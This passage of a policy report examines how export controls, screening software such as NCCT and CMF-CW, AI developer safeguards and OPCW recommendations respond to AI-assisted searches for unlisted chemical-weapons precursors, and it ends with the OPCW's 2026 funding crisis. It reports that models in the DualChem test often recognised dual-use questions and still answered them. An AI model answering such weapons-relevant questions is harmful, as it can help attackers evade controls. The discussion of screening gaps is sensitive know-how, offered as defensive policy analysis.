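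Other common tests cover even less. Beam's developer measured chemical knowledge with multiple-choice questions and scored the model on which of four letters it assigned the highest probability, without requiring a written answer.

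## Proposed responses and their costs

Tests such as DualChem measure what people can learn from AI. Most proposed responses apply later, when someone tries to use that knowledge to buy a chemical. Governments could broaden the control lists, and sellers and customs officers could check buyers more closely. AI developers could restrict what their models do, and international bodies could track the technology and share warnings. These measures would also burden lawful chemists and traders, who place almost all the orders and ask almost all the questions.

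### Software for broader lists

The most direct response to a search for unlisted substitutes is to list more chemicals. Entries that cover whole families of chemicals would do this fastest, but people without chemistry training struggle to apply them. Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, and colleagues have proposed using software to solve this problem. In 2023 they published a proposal to add family entries to the Australia Group's precursor list.

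The software starts with a chemical's name or registry number, which an officer can take from an export declaration. It converts this into a molecular structure, a description of the molecule's atoms and how they are joined. It then puts the structure into a standard form, so that different names for the same chemical should lead to the same result, and compares it with a database of controlled chemicals. For a chemical listed by name, the software looks for a match with the whole molecule. For a family, it looks for the shared core and checks whether the entry covers the parts attached to it.

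A program that checks a chemical against the definition of a controlled family lets a customs officer apply the family entry without understanding it. According to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), making this comparison by hand takes a trained chemist considerable time and is extremely difficult for an officer with no chemistry background. The OPCW already offers a searchable database, but it lists known family members one by one. The program can also identify a member that nobody had made when governments wrote the entry.

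The Stimson Center, a US think tank, led the project with Canadian government funding, and Costanzi's research group built the prototype. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University was the third partner, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. The partners unveiled the database in February 2021, and it later covered eight control and sanctions lists. A Canadian defence research centre tested the prototype in 2022, and the Stimson Center worked with Canada's border agency on another test.

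The prototype could match chemicals quickly in favourable conditions, but it was not ready for customs officers. They would have had to install commercial software and manually pick out the chemical from the other information on a declaration. The program could not process a batch of declarations, and testers often had to consult other databases before a search would work. These were serious faults for officers who review many declarations and are under pressure not to delay a shipment without a very good reason.

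The Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) describes two online workshops on what possible users needed from the software. Participants included customs and trade-control officials from 13 countries. Many said that a tool had to be affordable. They also wanted it to work offline and to run when a shipper submits its documents, which would leave more time to act on a match.

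American University has since released Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists (CMF-CW), a free web application that Costanzi wrote as new software. It covers the Convention's schedules, the Australia Group's precursor list and a munitions list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, another export control regime. This addresses the complaints about cost and installation, though the tool is poorly suited to border posts without an internet connection. The university's announcement includes no error rates and does not name any customs service that uses the tool. The release shows that the idea works as a product, but not that it stops more illicit shipments.

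CMF-CW also applies the lists as they stand, so an unlisted substitute will produce no match. Its main value against AI-assisted search is indirect. If officers can apply family entries easily, governments have less reason to avoid writing them, and more such entries would leave a buyer fewer unlisted chemicals to choose from. However, broad entries also cover chemicals with only ordinary uses, whose sellers would then need licences.

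### Nine real cases and 10,000 false alarms

Even an accurate screening check can flag far more lawful orders than illicit ones. Suppose companies receive one million chemical orders in a year, and ten of them are illicit. A check catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful orders. Staff would then have to examine about 10,000 lawful orders to find nine illicit ones, and only about one flagged order in 1,100 would be illicit.

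If each flagged order took half an hour to review, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or three people working full time for a year. A large government could afford those staff, but a small licensing office would find it much harder. Half an hour is also optimistic if someone has to telephone a foreign company and wait for documents. The reviews would also delay goods for 10,000 lawful customers.

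Now suppose governments broaden the list. The new check catches all ten illicit orders but flags 2% of the lawful ones. To find one more real case, staff have to review another 10,000 lawful orders. Stopping one shipment to a weapons programme might well justify the extra work, but only if there are enough staff to do it. If there are not, they will rush the reviews, and the larger list could lead to worse decisions about the illicit orders.

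Better matching software would not remove most of these false alarms, because many precursors are dual-use and an order for a listed chemical can be lawful. Even when the software identifies the chemical correctly, somebody still has to find out who is buying it and why.

End-user checks reduce the number of flagged orders that need a full investigation. In the same example, suppose that staff look into the buyer behind each flagged order and quickly clear 95% of the lawful ones, but also mistakenly clear one of the nine illicit ones. About 500 lawful orders and eight illicit ones remain. Roughly one order in 64 is now illicit, and trained investigators can give each order proper attention. The drawback is that one illicit order caught by the screening still goes through.

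Sellers are well placed to make the first check because they often know their customers and can ask questions before accepting payment. Customs officers usually see the shipment much later and know less about the buyer. In OpenAI's 2023 test, the supplier asked for an institutional address, but the parcel still reached the tester's home. Sellers also lose money when they turn down orders, and a small distributor may have nobody trained to judge an unfamiliar customer. New companies and researchers at little-known universities would probably face the most questions because they have no record to point to.

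Unlike a longer list, end-user checks can also raise suspicion about an order for an unlisted substitute and so trigger the catch-all rules.

### Refusals, monitoring and vetted access

AI developers can act before anyone places an order. The simplest measure is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can also add a separate filter that checks requests and answers, as ChemCrow's developers did with their check against the control lists.

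In Scale AI's DualChem test, models often identified a question as dual-use and still answered it. Better identification alone would therefore not make these models more restrictive.

It is less clear that the models were wrong to answer. A model that refused every DualChem question would fail many people with good reasons for asking. A student, a safety officer and someone planning an attack may all ask the same question in the same words. Customs officers face the same difficulty with dual-use chemicals. Searches for replacement chemicals are especially hard to judge because chemists make them routinely, for instance when a supplier runs out or a cheaper or safer ingredient becomes available.

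Monitoring gives a developer more evidence because staff or software can look at a series of requests together. A long run of questions about substitutes, alongside other worrying requests, may be more telling than a single question, which means little. But monitoring also makes requests less confidential. A drug company's requests may reveal compounds it has not yet patented, and it may not want another company's staff to read them. Like order screening, monitoring also produces false alarms because nearly all users are honest. Each alarm needs a reviewer who knows enough chemistry to tell an odd research project from a dangerous one.

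Vetted access screens users rather than individual questions. The OPCW working group on AI suggested that vendors of synthesis-planning software, which proposes ways to make a chemical, could verify users' identities before giving them advanced capabilities and, where appropriate, check their employer and purpose. An approved chemist could then get full answers to questions that the public version refuses.

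Vetting users is probably least burdensome for chemists at large companies or universities, who can prove their affiliation once. It is worse for students, independent inventors and people at small firms. Chemists in countries with few well-known institutions could also be worse off, which would add to the existing complaint that export controls keep poorer countries from ordinary technology. Vetting also does little to predict what an approved person will do later, so a developer would still need some monitoring.

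The group also suggested testing models for especially dangerous capabilities before release. It took this idea from research on AI tools for biology and thought a similar approach might suit chemistry software. A developer that finds a problem at this stage can still change the model or limit who may use it. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access.

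An AI developer may see someone look for a substitute chemical but will not usually see whether they buy it, while the seller sees only an order for an ordinary chemical. Either company might notice something suspicious if it had the other's information, but routine sharing would expose a great deal of lawful research and trade. If companies instead reported only serious concerns to the authorities, this would protect privacy better but miss more cases.

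### The OPCW group's recommendations

The OPCW working group made 16 recommendations in March 2026. Many concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as software to process the declarations that states submit. Three deal more directly with people outside the OPCW who might misuse AI or whose products others might misuse.

One recommendation is that OPCW staff keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI synthesis-planning software and related tools. The group wanted staff to focus particularly on platforms that the public can use without verification. Staff would record what kind of access each vendor offers and whether it already checks users or filters requests, then contact the companies whose tools raise the greatest concern. Being listed would not be an endorsement.

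The OPCW has no power to license these companies. The recommendation asks it to raise awareness and promote good practice, which vendors could ignore. Some vendors may not know that the Convention is relevant to their software, and outreach could inform them at little cost. A company that sees user checks as a threat to its sales will probably adopt them only if national law requires them.

The group also recommended partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and scientific journals. It noted that traditional outreach no longer reaches everyone it needs to as automated laboratories and related businesses multiply. It suggested encouraging laboratories that run experiments for remote customers to check their users, become familiar with control lists and set up internal procedures for spotting suspicious requests. Careful chemical exporters already take on similar duties.

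The third recommendation is to develop a list of indicators that would help national authorities recognise misuse of AI. These could include unusual query patterns on synthesis platforms and work on toxic or scheduled chemicals without a legitimate context. The group reasoned that as more chemical work moves onto computers, evidence of a weapons project may appear there before it appears in purchases or equipment. It wanted the list to cover accidental misuse as well and to change with the technology, and suggested developing it in workshops with experts from member states.

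Indicators would share the weakness of the screening check in the invented example. The group's suggestions include rapid work on new precursors, which an ordinary research team may also be doing. An authority would need to know the context, which the software vendor or the user's employer is more likely to know than a government office. Publishing a detailed list would help more companies, but it would also help people who want to avoid attention.

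It is unclear whether the OPCW has adopted any of the three. At the Executive Council's session in March 2026, the UK government welcomed the Scientific Advisory Board's recommendations on emerging technologies, but its support doesn't fund a vendor list or oblige the OPCW to write one.

### Who will pay

The OPCW received this advice shortly before a financial crisis. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) wrote in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and warned that this put critical work at risk. He had already organised a letter with 18 other experts to the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. The letter, reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), put the unpaid US contribution for 2026 at $17 million, about a fifth of the OPCW's annual budget. The United States had voted for that budget the year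 before.

Koblentz was campaigning for the money, but other evidence supports his account. According to the letter, the OPCW's independent financial advisers had warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections, possibly from mid-August. On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that missing US payments were the main cause. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the destruction of banned munitions in Syria was among the work at risk.

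This is strong evidence that the OPCW lacks money but much weaker evidence about export controls. National governments pay for their own licensing offices and customs services, and could keep them fully staffed while the OPCW cut its inspections. The shortage affects the working group's plans more directly. Besides the vendor list and workshops, the group asked the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers and to run a training programme for member states. New projects like these will be difficult to start while the OPCW is pausing existing work.
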